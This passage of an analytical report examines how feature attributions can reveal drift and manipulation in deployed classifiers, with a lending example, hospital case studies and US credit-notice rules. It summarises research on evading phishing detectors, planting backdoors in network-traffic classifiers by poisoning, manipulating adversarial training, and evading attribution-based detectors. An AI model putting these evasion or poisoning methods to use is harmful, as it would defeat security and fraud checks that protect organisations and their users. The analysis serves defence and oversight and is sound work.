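Hardt and colleagues doubt that the lender could keep its scorecard secret for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate an unpublished classifier from the data they can observe. A broker who files hundreds of applications has far more of this data than a single applicant.

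An important limitation of the model for lending is that it treats every change as cosmetic, so an applicant who pays off a debt counts the same as one who invents a career. The lender should welcome the repayment because it makes the loan safer. The lender therefore needs to know which features people can change without becoming better borrowers, and no attribution can identify them.

### Phishing pages that still have to work

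In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) measured how much evasion depends on what an attacker can change. They collected 348,739 web pages, about 40 per cent of them phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Six classifiers used 52 features of each page's address and code to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. The attack moved the most important features towards values typical of legitimate pages. It required knowledge of the features and their averages but no access to the classifier.

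Gressel and colleagues first changed the feature values freely, regardless of whether any real page could have them. They then built altered pages, adding only invisible elements and requiring the pages to look and work as before. The table gives the percentage fall in the share of phishing pages each classifier detected.

| Classifier | Free changes to feature values | Working pages |
|---|---|---|
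| Decision tree | 98.7% | 24.0% |
| Neural network for tables (fastai) | 100% | 21.1% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 100% | 12.7% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 10.7% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 1.4% |

The average success rate with working pages was 13.05 per cent, so experiments that edit only the numbers in a table can greatly exaggerate the danger. Logistic regression was among the easiest classifiers to fool with unrestricted changes, but by far the hardest to fool with working pages. This is probably because its decisions depended mostly on features that the added elements could not change, as the strategic model would predict.

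The figures for working pages probably understate the success rate of a determined attacker, who could also edit the address or remove parts of the page. Gressel and colleagues also point out that a success rate of 13 per cent is attractive to someone who produces phishing pages in bulk. The decision tree's detection rate fell from 94.7 to 72.0 per cent, but the operator might not notice, because overall accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points if one page in 1,000 were a phishing page.

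### Backdoors in network-traffic classifiers

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, attacked classifiers through their training data, whereas evasion leaves the classifier unchanged. Their classifiers summarise each computer's connections over 30 seconds and label the result, for example as normal traffic or the work of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attacker could add connections to traffic that later became training data, but could not remove traffic, change labels or interfere with the training process. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the trained classifier accept malicious traffic containing a planted pattern.

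When the attacker altered 1 per cent of the training data, up to 95 per cent of the test cases with the pattern fooled the classifier. The researchers counted only cases that an unpoisoned classifier had labelled correctly. With 0.1 per cent altered, the rate still reached 70 per cent against gradient-boosted trees.

Poisoning hardly changed performance on ordinary traffic. The F1 score changed by less than 0.037 on average in the main botnet experiments, and by between 0.002 and 0.046 on the other datasets. For comparison, the two types of unpoisoned classifier that Severi and colleagues trained, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, scored 0.959 and 0.927 on the botnet data, a difference of 0.032. An operator has no unpoisoned version of the classifier to compare with, and would have little reason to suspect an attack from a score in that range.

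To design the pattern, the attacker needs to know which features matter to the classifier. Severi and colleagues tried SHAP values, which require many queries to the victim's classifier, and simpler estimates from a decision tree trained on a small sample of similar data. The simpler estimates worked at least as well on average. Limiting access to a model's explanations would therefore not have stopped this attack.

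The form of the features made more difference. When another network first compressed the traffic into its own features, altering 1 per cent of the data fooled the classifier in only 7 per cent of test cases, while altering 10 per cent fooled it in 63 per cent.

Severi and colleagues trained an isolation forest, the anomaly detector that Ozechi used for card fraud, on clean data and then used it to search for poisoned training records. It did better than chance but was far too weak to clean a dataset. The area under its precision–recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.01 if 1 per cent of the records were poisoned.

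Attributions also reveal little before anyone uses a backdoor. Suppose a poisoned scorecard adds 10 points when an application combines a particular loan purpose, amount and branch, and no honest applicant has ever used that combination. The software computes an honest applicant's attributions by mixing that person's values with baseline values, and the mixture almost never contains all three trigger values. The attributions therefore look the same as those of a clean scorecard.

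When a fraudulent application uses the combination, the extra 10 points appear only when the last of the three features is added. Each feature is last in a third of all possible orders, so each gets about 3.3 points. If purpose, amount and branch normally have attributions near zero, this application looks very unusual. A check on individual cases could catch the first such application, but 100 of them among 200,000 would move each feature's average attribution by only 0.0017 points.

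Poisoning a lender's training data would probably cost much more than poisoning a network monitor's. Anyone with a computer on the network can generate traffic, but an attacker who cannot change the labels has to supply loans that are repaid. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of a training set of 200,000 loans would take 200 such loans. The experiments are stronger evidence about classifiers that learn from data outsiders can produce cheaply, such as messages, clicks and connections.

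### Altered images that raise ordinary accuracy

Severi and colleagues kept ordinary performance nearly level, whereas the manipulation in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) improves it. It targets image classifiers that undergo adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from images that an algorithm keeps altering to fool it. Tao and colleagues distinguish robust features, which a small alteration can't change much, from fragile ones, which help predict the label but which an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training is supposed to make a model ignore the fragile ones.

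Tao and colleagues altered every training image by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 to make it easier to classify. This strengthened the link between the fragile features and the labels. They trained one model on the original images and one on the altered images, and tested both on ordinary and attacked images.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, original training data | Ordinary accuracy, altered training data | Accuracy under attack, original | Accuracy under attack, altered |
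|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 82.17% | 88.07% | 50.63% | 37.61% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95% | 96.06% | 57.15% | 38.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 28.38% | 21.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 22.99% | 15.61% |

On all four datasets, an operator who compared the two models by ordinary accuracy would choose the one that is easier to attack.

The team explains the effect with a simple model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One robust feature has an average of $y$, and each of $d$ fragile features has a much smaller average of $\eta y$. All of them have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An attacker can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$, and adversarial training in effect subtracts $\epsilon$ from the strength of each feature before deciding whether to use it. With clean data and $\epsilon$ greater than $\eta$, nothing is left of the fragile features,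 and the model ignores them. If someone has added $\epsilon$ to their strength in the training data, what remains is

$$(\eta + \epsilon) - \epsilon = \eta$$

The subtraction only undoes the manipulation, so the model uses the fragile features just as it would have without any defence.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\sigma$ is 1/3 and there are 1,200 fragile features. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary cases and 99.7 per cent under attack. One that uses all the features is slightly more accurate on ordinary cases, where it is almost always right, but it is right only about 0.1 per cent of the time under attack.

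The formula also suggests the remedy of training against larger alterations than one expects to meet. In the simple model, subtracting $\epsilon + \eta$ removes the fragile features again. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, raising the limit on alterations in training from 8 steps to 14 brought accuracy under attack back to 52.92 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell to 80.00 per cent.

The poisoning raises ordinary accuracy only for models with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary accuracy of a model without it fell from 94.23 to 75.92 per cent, a drop any operator would notice, and its accuracy under attack was zero with both clean and poisoned data. The attacker must also control most of the training data. When only a fifth of the images were altered, accuracy under attack was 50.56 per cent, about the same as with clean data. The result is most relevant to organisations that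 train on a complete dataset from a supplier they do not fully trust.

### Detecting attacks from unusual attributions

If an attack makes a classifier decide for unusual reasons, the attributions for that single case may reveal the attack. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) proposed this method for images in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They compute SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's next-to-last layer and train a second network to distinguish the values of normal images from those of attacked ones. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, and the attributions combined parts of the usual patterns for cars and cats.

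The detector had an AUC of about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of handwritten digits, and it also worked on kinds of attack that it had not seen in training. But an operator can't tell from the AUC how many false alarms the detector will produce at a useful threshold. The method also depends on the model using different features for normal and attacked images. That difference may be smaller in a model trained on Tao and colleagues' altered images, which make it rely on fragile features.

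*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to tabular data. Its rule records the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among the normal training cases in each class. It flags a new case if any of its SHAP values lies outside the range for the class the model assigned it. Comparing cases within a class is useful for the lender because, in January, an income attribution of −3 was normal for a refused applicant but never occurred among approved ones. An approved applicant with −3 should therefore be checked.

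The experiments tested the rule with seven attacks on four tree-based models and three datasets. Two of the attacks adjusted each case by querying the model repeatedly, and the number of queries per case averaged from about 300 to more than 120,000. No loan applicant could apply that often. These two attacks almost always succeeded on the Twitter and hospital data. The other five used a substitute model and tried each case on the real one only once, and their success varied much more.

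Detection rates varied widely. The last column of the table gives a rough upper limit on false alarms, derived from the rule itself. If a class has $n$ distinct training cases, a new honest case has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of having the highest or lowest value yet on a given feature. With $p$ features, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most $2p/(n+1)$.

| Data | Features | Share of successful attacks detected | Upper limit on false alarms, smaller class |
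|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users, hateful or not | 115 | 22–100% | 56% |
| Intensive-care patients, died or survived | 74 | 0–29% | 2.5% |
| Video streams, high or low resolution | 23 | 0–90% | 0.6% |

The high rates on the Twitter data are therefore hard to interpret. The data had only about 400 distinct hateful users to learn from, so the normal ranges are narrow and many honest cases may fall outside them. Some rates are also based on very few attacks, including one of the 100 per cent figures, for a random forest, which comes from about five successful attacks. The 90 per cent rate on the video data is more impressive, because false alarms can explain little of it.

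Comparing cases within a class usually helped. For the random forest on the video data, the rule caught 67 per cent of cases from one query-based attack and 88 per cent from the other, while a rule that used one range for all classes caught none. But the single range did better in 9 of the 84 comparisons. This should be impossible, because the single range includes the range of every class, so any case outside it must also be outside the range for its class. The two calculations must have differed in some other way, which makes the size of the improvement less certain than it appears from the reported statistics.

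Itzhakev and colleagues also tried detectors that use only the input values, with false-alarm rates between 0.07 and 4.99 per cent. These often caught different attacks from the SHAP rule, so an operator would benefit from running both. On the Twitter data, one input detector found every case of an attack on gradient-boosted trees, while the SHAP rule found 26 per cent. On the video data, the SHAP rule caught another attack 90 per cent of the time, while the input detectors missed it almost every time.

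Staff can use such a detector only if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 200,000 applications are fraudulent and the detector catches 90 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.07 per cent, it also flags about 140 honest applicants, so nearly 40 per cent of the flagged cases are frauds. At 4.99 per cent, it flags almost 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged cases is a fraud.

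None of the seven attacks tried to avoid the detectors. Fidel and colleagues acknowledge that the best defences of their time fell short against attackers who adapt to them, and a rule based on fixed ranges seems especially easy to adapt to. An attacker who knows the ranges can stay inside them. One who copies every feature of a genuine approved applicant will produce exactly the same attributions, so no check on the application alone can help. But the attacker now has to fake a plausible income as well as a career. In the strategic model, the detector has raised the effort needed for a false application from 0.5 towards 5, and tests against informed attackers should measure that increase. Someone who controls the model as well as the inputs can also make its explanations misleading, so attributions alone are not enough to show that a model is sound if an untrusted party has built or altered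 it.

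## Evidence from hospital records and a service in operation

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the shift or the attack. A few teams have tracked attributions on real records over months or years, as patients, procedures and data systems changed. Most of these records come from hospitals, where staff usually learn the outcome within hours or days, so the teams could compare the attributions with the model's performance.

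### An emergency department at the start of the pandemic

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues studied 82,402 visits by adults to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital between 1 April 2019 and 30 April 2020. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict at triage (the first assessment) whether the hospital would admit the patient. The features included age, mode of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and earlier diagnoses. The team worked from past records, so the model did not influence anyone's care.

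The model learned from the earliest 40,309 visits. Its AUC (often called AUROC in medical papers) was 0.856 on the next 37,367 visits and 0.826 on the 4,726 after the national lockdown of 23 March 2020.

In the first weeks of March, fewer people were walking in and the share of patients admitted was rising. The attributions of respiration rate and arrival mode were already changing, but the weekly AUC had not yet dropped significantly. Duckworth and colleagues include the weeks between the first registered COVID-19 death in the UK and the lockdown in the pre-pandemic test data, so the AUC of 0.856 covers them.

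To compare one week with another, the team normalised the attributions. For each patient, they divided the size of each feature's attribution by the total for all features:

$$s_j(x) = \frac{|S_j(x)|}{\sum_k |S_k(x)|}$$

During the pandemic, the patients who still came to hospital were more likely to need a bed. The model's attributions were therefore larger on average, which could have made many features seem to gain importance at once. Normalised values always add up to 1, so they show which features gained relative to the others. For the lender, income accounts for 100 per cent of the total in January. In June it accounts for 40 per cent among approved applicants and 80 per cent among refused ones. The June average across all applicants is 56 per cent for income and 44 per cent for employment.

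One drawback of normalisation is that a rise in one feature's share lowers the others. If two features each move a patient's score by 2, each has a share of 50 per cent. If the first then moves it by 6, the second's share falls to 25 per cent, although it still moves the score by 2. Normalisation also gives a patient whose score is close to the average as much weight as one whose score is extreme.

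Changes in record keeping explain part of what the team found. Staff began recording vital signs for a larger share of patients. The hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific symptoms, such as low blood oxygen, in a second field called the triage discriminator. As a result, the discriminator became more important and the complaint less so. Arrival mode also became more important because fewer people walked in, and those who came by ambulance were generally more ill.

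Duckworth and colleagues argue that such changes could prompt a hospital to retrain its model before performance falls much. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the team chose afterwards to plot the three features whose share had risen most since the start of the pandemic and the three whose share had fallen most. In any long list of features, some shares will have risen and others fallen. The team set no alarm level in advance, so nobody knows how many false alarms there would have been. Respiration rate's share also peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, while the AUC was stable. A sensitive alarm would have gone off then, which might help a hospital plan for flu but would be a poor reason to retrain the model.

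The weekly AUC is also too imprecise to show that performance was unchanged. The 95 per cent interval for the pre-pandemic test data extends about 0.0035 either side of the estimate. An ordinary week had only about 1,500 visits, so its interval is roughly five times as wide, or 0.017 either side. A fall of 0.015, half of the eventual loss, could easily have gone unnoticed in a single week.

The admission rate, the hospital's equivalent of the approval rate, rose sharply, so a simple chart of admissions would have shown that something was happening. Average precision, a summary of how many predicted admissions are correct, rose during the pandemic while the AUC fell. It rose because admissions had become more common, which makes any prediction of admission more likely to be right. But with the threshold set to catch three quarters of admissions, the model raised more false alarms about patients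 who went home.

### Faults in a hospital's operating records

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tracked attributions of the loss in *Explainable AI for Trees*, rather than attributions of the prediction as the Southampton team did. Loss attributions show whether each feature reduces or increases the model's error. Their model predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, which a hospital needs to know to schedule operations. The data cover 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016, with 2,185 features for each procedure. Lundberg and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on the first year of data and ran them on the next three to simulate use in the hospitals.

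The team first charted the usual measure, the squared error averaged over 1,000 neighbouring procedures. It rose when the training data ended, as expected, and then showed short spikes that were hard to distinguish from random variation. Charts of the loss attributions for individual features showed three problems, only the first of which the team had introduced deliberately.

| Feature | What happened | Planted or real | Attribution of the loss |
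|---|---|---|---|
| Room 6 | The researchers swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through | Planted | Changed from negative (helpful) to positive (harmful) |
| General anaesthesia | A fault left the field blank for some procedures at one hospital | Real | Short spike early in the simulated deployment |
| Atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure | The procedure became faster | Real | Rose gradually until the feature made predictions worse |

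The swap did not show in the overall error because the two rooms handled only a small share of the procedures. An input monitor would also miss the swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often, since each room's label would appear as often as before.

The field was blank because of a broken link in the hospital's record system. The system was supposed to fill in the type of anaesthesia when staff completed a note on starting general anaesthesia, but for a time it did not. Lundberg and colleagues learned of the fault only after they saw the spike and went back to the hospital's records. Without the anaesthesia field, the model had to rely on the other features for these patients, so the reasons for its predictions almost certainly changed.

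The heart procedure shows a different problem, concept drift, which attributions of the prediction would not have revealed. In atrial fibrillation ablation, doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue to correct an irregular heartbeat. During the three years, the hospital began to use a catheter that freezes the tissue, better catheters for burning it, and specialised technicians who shortened the preparation, but the model continued to treat the procedure as slow.

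With 2,185 features, some charts will show a trend by chance, but chance is an implausible explanation for the trend in the heart procedure. A comparison of early and late ablations gave a p-value of $5.4 \times 10^{-19}$, which is still only about $10^{-15}$ after multiplying by 2,185 to allow for the number of features. The team also found a medical cause and confirmed with separate hospital data that the procedures had become shorter.

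A hospital knows how long an operation took on the same day, but a lender relying on this method would have to wait until borrowers defaulted to find a fault such as a blank income field. Counting blank fields would reveal the fault the next morning.

### A failing feature at Google

In a post, Taly and Sato describe an incident on a live service. In October 2019, a monitoring system alerted Claudiu Gruia, a Google software engineer whose models recommend content to billions of users, that a feature the post calls F1 had lost importance. Another team produced F1, and a Google infrastructure migration had left it without values for many cases. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, gained importance in F1's place, and the model's quality recovered.

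Accuracy had also dropped a great deal, so the error rate did not stay stable while the model's reasons changed. The case supports using attributions as an early warning while outcomes are missing. It is unclear how much time the alert saved, because the post gives no figures for the loss of accuracy and no date when an accuracy monitor would have detected it. The post also doesn't compare the alert with a simple count of missing values, which should have risen as soon as F1 disappeared.

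The account also comes from Google, which published it two years later in a post introducing attribution monitoring as a new function of its cloud service. Google therefore had good reason to choose an incident in which the method worked, and no outsider has published a check of the details.

The retrained model is closer to an example of a hidden change than the incident itself. Before the migration, the service relied on F1. After the repair, quality had recovered, but the service relied more on F4 and F6. Someone who compared only accuracy before the migration and after the repair might have concluded that nothing had changed. Such a shift may not matter for recommendations, but it would matter to a lender if F1 were a verified feature and F4 an unverified one.

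### Later hospital studies

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024), Dong, Sinha and colleagues analysed 227,087 heart operations at 42 UK hospitals. They trained several models on operations from 2012 to 2016 to predict death in hospital, then tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. Gradient-boosted trees did best overall, but their AUC fell by about 0.018 from 0.843 over the 27 months.

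Age and the operation's urgency became less important at about the same times as performance dropped, in late 2017 and the summer of 2018. The mix of urgent and planned operations also changed sharply in those months. The study offers no example of the reasons changing without performance also changing, or the reverse.

The monthly importance figures are also uncertain. Dong and colleagues calculated them by cross-validation, repeatedly splitting each month's data into training and test sets, so the figures do not describe one fixed model over time. An average month had about 2,600 operations and, at the overall death rate of 2.76 per cent, about 70 deaths. Some of the changes in importance could come from fitting models to so few deaths.

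One of the study's metrics, the adjusted Brier score, did not decline significantly for the gradient-boosted trees. This score is 1 minus the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, and it can hardly change when deaths are rare. The model scored 0.976, and giving every patient the same risk of 2.76 per cent would score 0.973. A hospital that monitored only this score would have missed both the fall in AUC and the changes in importance.

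Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found a similar disagreement between metrics at an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on records of 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on records of 455,496 visits from the next six years. The AUC averaged 0.875 in the later years, slightly above the 0.860 on the original data. But when the team added up the predicted risks to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day, they were off by an average of 7.4 beds. The department had about 208 visits a day and roughly 30 per cent of patients were admitted, so the error was about an eighth of the beds needed.

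The AUC could stay high because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a model doubled everyone's predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the hospital would reserve twice as many beds. Retraining every three or six months reduced the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. Williams and colleagues computed SHAP values for the model they retrained every quarter, but pooled them over all six years. The pooled values show that time since the last hospital admission was the most useful feature overall, but not whether its importance changed.

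A study of chest X-rays gives better evidence that a metric can stay level while the inputs change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 images from a hospital group in Ontario and a neural network that detects 14 conditions. The network's average AUC hardly moved during the first wave of COVID-19, but a test that compared both the images and the network's outputs with earlier ones detected the change in inputs after a delay.

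Kore and colleagues did not track attributions, partly because of statistical criticism of SHAP values, so it is unclear whether the network still relied on the same parts of the lungs. Their test also needed a lot of data. When they artificially raised the share of male patients, the test reached significance with 4,000 images only after a 40 per cent increase, and never with 500 images. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

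Stable performance in a changing hospital is not unusual. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* covers a model for managing blood tests for infection from October 2021 to September 2022, when the hospital was changing its COVID-19 rules every month. Control charts of three performance measures showed no violations during that period, but they don't show whether the model's reasons were as stable as its performance.

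### Credit and fraud

Two studies from 2026 track attributions in credit and fraud. *CredWise* (2026) compares the SHAP ranking of a credit-risk model's features in 2017 and 2018. The rank correlation was 0.9959, and the five most important features were the same in both years. The inputs changed more. The PSI for the share of revolving credit that borrowers were using reached 0.33 by 2018, which counts as a large change. Here the applicants changed and the ranking of reasons hardly did, which is the opposite of what happened at the lender in June. But a ranking may not show a change in a small group of applicants.

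In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) trained a fraud model on three months of card transactions, then computed each feature's share of the total attribution in each of the next 21 months. From one month to the next, the shares moved by an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.012 for all transactions and 0.057 for the fraudulent ones. Wu concludes that an overall chart can look flat while the reasons for flagging fraud change.

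Chance may explain much of the difference, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds. Wu tested how sample size affects the distance for all transactions and got 0.017 with 1,000 transactions a month, 0.012 with 2,000 and 0.009 with 5,000. These distances shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would. Extending the pattern to 400 transactions gives about 0.027, nearly half the distance for frauds. To separate chance from a real difference, Wu would have to draw equally small samples of ordinary transactions.

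The transactions were also synthetic. Wu had a real dataset as well, but did not compute attributions for it because its owner had anonymised most of the features. Ozechi did study explanations on real card transactions, but the model's performance fell over the same periods.

### The number of confirmed cases

None of these studies and incidents shows that the reasons behind decisions changed while outcome metrics stayed the same, though three come close. In Southampton, the AUC did not fall significantly in early March 2020, but the estimate was imprecise and the admission rate was rising. The blank anaesthesia field had no clear effect on the overall error, but it affected only some procedures and probably made their predictions worse. Google's repaired model relied on different features from the original, but the company published no figures showing that the two were equally accurate.

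A count of zero is weak evidence that such changes are rare, because an organisation has little chance of noticing one. Engineers usually investigate when performance falls, so they are least likely to examine cases where it stays level. Many also lack the necessary charts of attributions. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models within hospital record systems, has a dashboard for performance and the distributions of features, labels and predictions. A hospital that charts only these would have no history of attributions to consult.

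An organisation that notices a change in the reasons behind its model's decisions may not publish it. If a bank announced that its fraud model had begun to rely on an unverified field, criminals would learn which field to falsify. Even Google's post, which presents a success, identifies the features only by code. Outsiders can seldom check, because hospitals must protect patients' privacy and the owners of financial data often remove feature names.

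Confirming that a metric has stayed the same is also hard. The hospital would need about 18,000 visits, or twelve weeks of ordinary traffic, to estimate the Southampton model's AUC to within 0.005. The pandemic changed the department's mix of patients in much less time.

Lenders could still find cases in old records that nobody noticed at the time. Attributions depend only on the model, the inputs and the baseline, so a lender that has kept all three can compute them for any past month and compare them with the known approval and default rates.

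## What credit rules make lenders record and monitor

US lenders already record some of the reasons behind their decisions because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to know them. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account, makes its terms less favourable or declines to raise a limit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the person how to get them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes this requirement as a way to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit.

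The lender must name the factors behind a low score. Telling the applicant only that the score was too low isn't enough, and it would be useless for monitoring because it repeats the outcome. The lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, so the reasons are available long before any repayment data. Under Section 1002.12 of Regulation B, the lender must also keep a consumer's application and the statement of reasons for 25 months after the notice.

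### From points to a reason code

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "length of employment", that names a main reason for a denial. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two ways to choose these reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

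For a scorecard that only adds points, each shortfall is a Shapley value with its sign reversed. The first method uses applicants who barely passed as the baseline, and the second uses all applicants.

Neural networks and tree ensembles don't assign points to each factor, so a lender can instead compute attributions for the refused applicant, sort them from the most negative, and translate the first few into phrases. The CFPB accepts any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but the comment doesn't mention Shapley values.

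The reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors that its system actually scores, so the type of Shapley value matters. Scorecard A, for example, uses payslips and ignores the tick box that matched them in every past record. For an applicant with no payslips and an unticked box, conditional Shapley values attribute −0.25 to each factor, so the lender could cite the box even though it had no effect on the score. Interventional values attribute −0.5 to the payslips and 0 to the box.

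### Counting codes month by month

A lender can monitor its reasons for refusing applicants simply by counting how often it cites each reason code. It can then compare each code's share with that of an earlier month, using a stability index or any test for counts.

The result depends on the averages. The CFPB lets lenders calculate them either while developing the system or while using it. The table applies the first method to the running example, in which everyone approved scores exactly 10, the cut-off.

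| Refused applicants | Averages from | Income shortfall | Employment shortfall | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January (40) | January | 5 | 0 | income |
| June (40) | January | 6 | −1 | income |
| June (40) | June | 0 | 5 | employment |

If a lender keeps using January's averages, it sends 40 letters citing income in both months, so its count doesn't show the change. If it recalculates the averages each month, the count changes from 40 letters citing income to 40 citing employment. Both sets of letters follow a method that the CFPB accepts.

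In July the lender replaces the scorecard with one that drops income, and the same 40 people fail. Employment is now the only factor scored, so every letter has to cite it. This time the codes switch for the lender using January's averages, while the lender using monthly averages gets employment in both June and July. A lender that wants to catch both changes should count the codes with both sets of averages, whichever it uses for its letters. It should also record the date of any routine update to the averages, because an update alone can change the codes.

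Small lenders need to allow for chance. If a lender refuses 40 applications a month and a reason code usually accounts for half of them, that code's monthly share has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 80,000 refusals, it is about 0.2 points.

Unlike attributions of the score, codes cover decisions made outside the model. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a rule rejects everyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must cite the bankruptcy. A new rule of this kind would show up in the codes even if the scores and their attributions stayed the same. Codes for incomplete applications could also reveal a broken data feed, but only if the lender needs the missing information to decide and the applicant could provide it.

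### What the codes leave out

The most serious gap for fraud detection is that approvals have no codes. A lender can notify an applicant of approval by handing over the card or the money, so no letter would record how much June's 60 approvals depended on claims about employment. A successful false claim also removes a code, because the lender would have refused the truthful application and stated a reason. In the month when a broker coaches ten of the 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses 396 people, all mainly because of income, just as in January.

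No rule prevents the lender from also producing codes for approvals. For each approved applicant, it could find the factor on which they are furthest above the average for refused applicants. In January this would be income for all 60. In the broker's month it would be income for 594 people and employment for ten, and employment had never been the reason before. At a real lender, some honest approvals would also rest on employment, so ten more would be harder to notice.

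The lists of reasons are also short. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A factor can therefore gain influence without entering the list, just as age stayed outside the top five in Zafar and colleagues' COMPAS experiment. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the stated reason would be the same if a new model began to penalise long residence.

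Letters that give reasons in broad phrases don't show changes within a group of features. If the lender uses "employment" for both the payslip and the tick box, an applicant with neither gets the same letter from scorecard A as from scorecard B, which uses only the box. To tell the scorecards apart, the lender would have to store the exact feature behind each phrase.

Codes from explanation software also share its errors. An endnote in the 2022 circular warned that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. Ozechi recommends that lenders also generate new explanations after every retraining.

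The letters also help people who want to manipulate the scorecard. A broker who files hundreds of applications receives a stated reason for each refusal and can learn which claims to inflate. This risk comes with telling honest applicants the truth, and it gives lenders a good reason to verify the factors that the letters cite most often.

### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that tick the closest reason on its sample form. According to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, the second circular rejected reasons that were "overly broad, vague" or otherwise uninformative.

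The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the law applies to algorithms, but ECOA still requires specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports a new "Circular 2026-03". Its description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake, and it would be unwise to rely on the reported circular without an official copy.

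The bureau did change other parts of Regulation B in 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for particular groups. It also removes liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. Its effective date was 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule does not amend section 1002.9, which contains the duty to give reasons. A separate rule of 1 May revises the collection of data on small-business lending, with compliance from 1 January 2028, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

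The end of disparate-impact liability may still weaken lenders' incentive to monitor reasons. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy breaks the rule only if somebody designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. If retraining moved weight from income to a closer proxy for sex, a lender that never noticed would seem to have no liability under ECOA on the bureau's reading.

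The same commentary requires lenders to check periodically that a scoring system still predicts risk, but only if the system meets the standard for using age as a predictor. The bureau suggests looking at the delinquency rate in each band of scores, or comparing recent applicants with those used to validate the system. These methods check outcomes and the applicant population, not the reasons for decisions.

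### What bank supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued revised guidance for banks on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), replaces SR 11-7, which had applied since April 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

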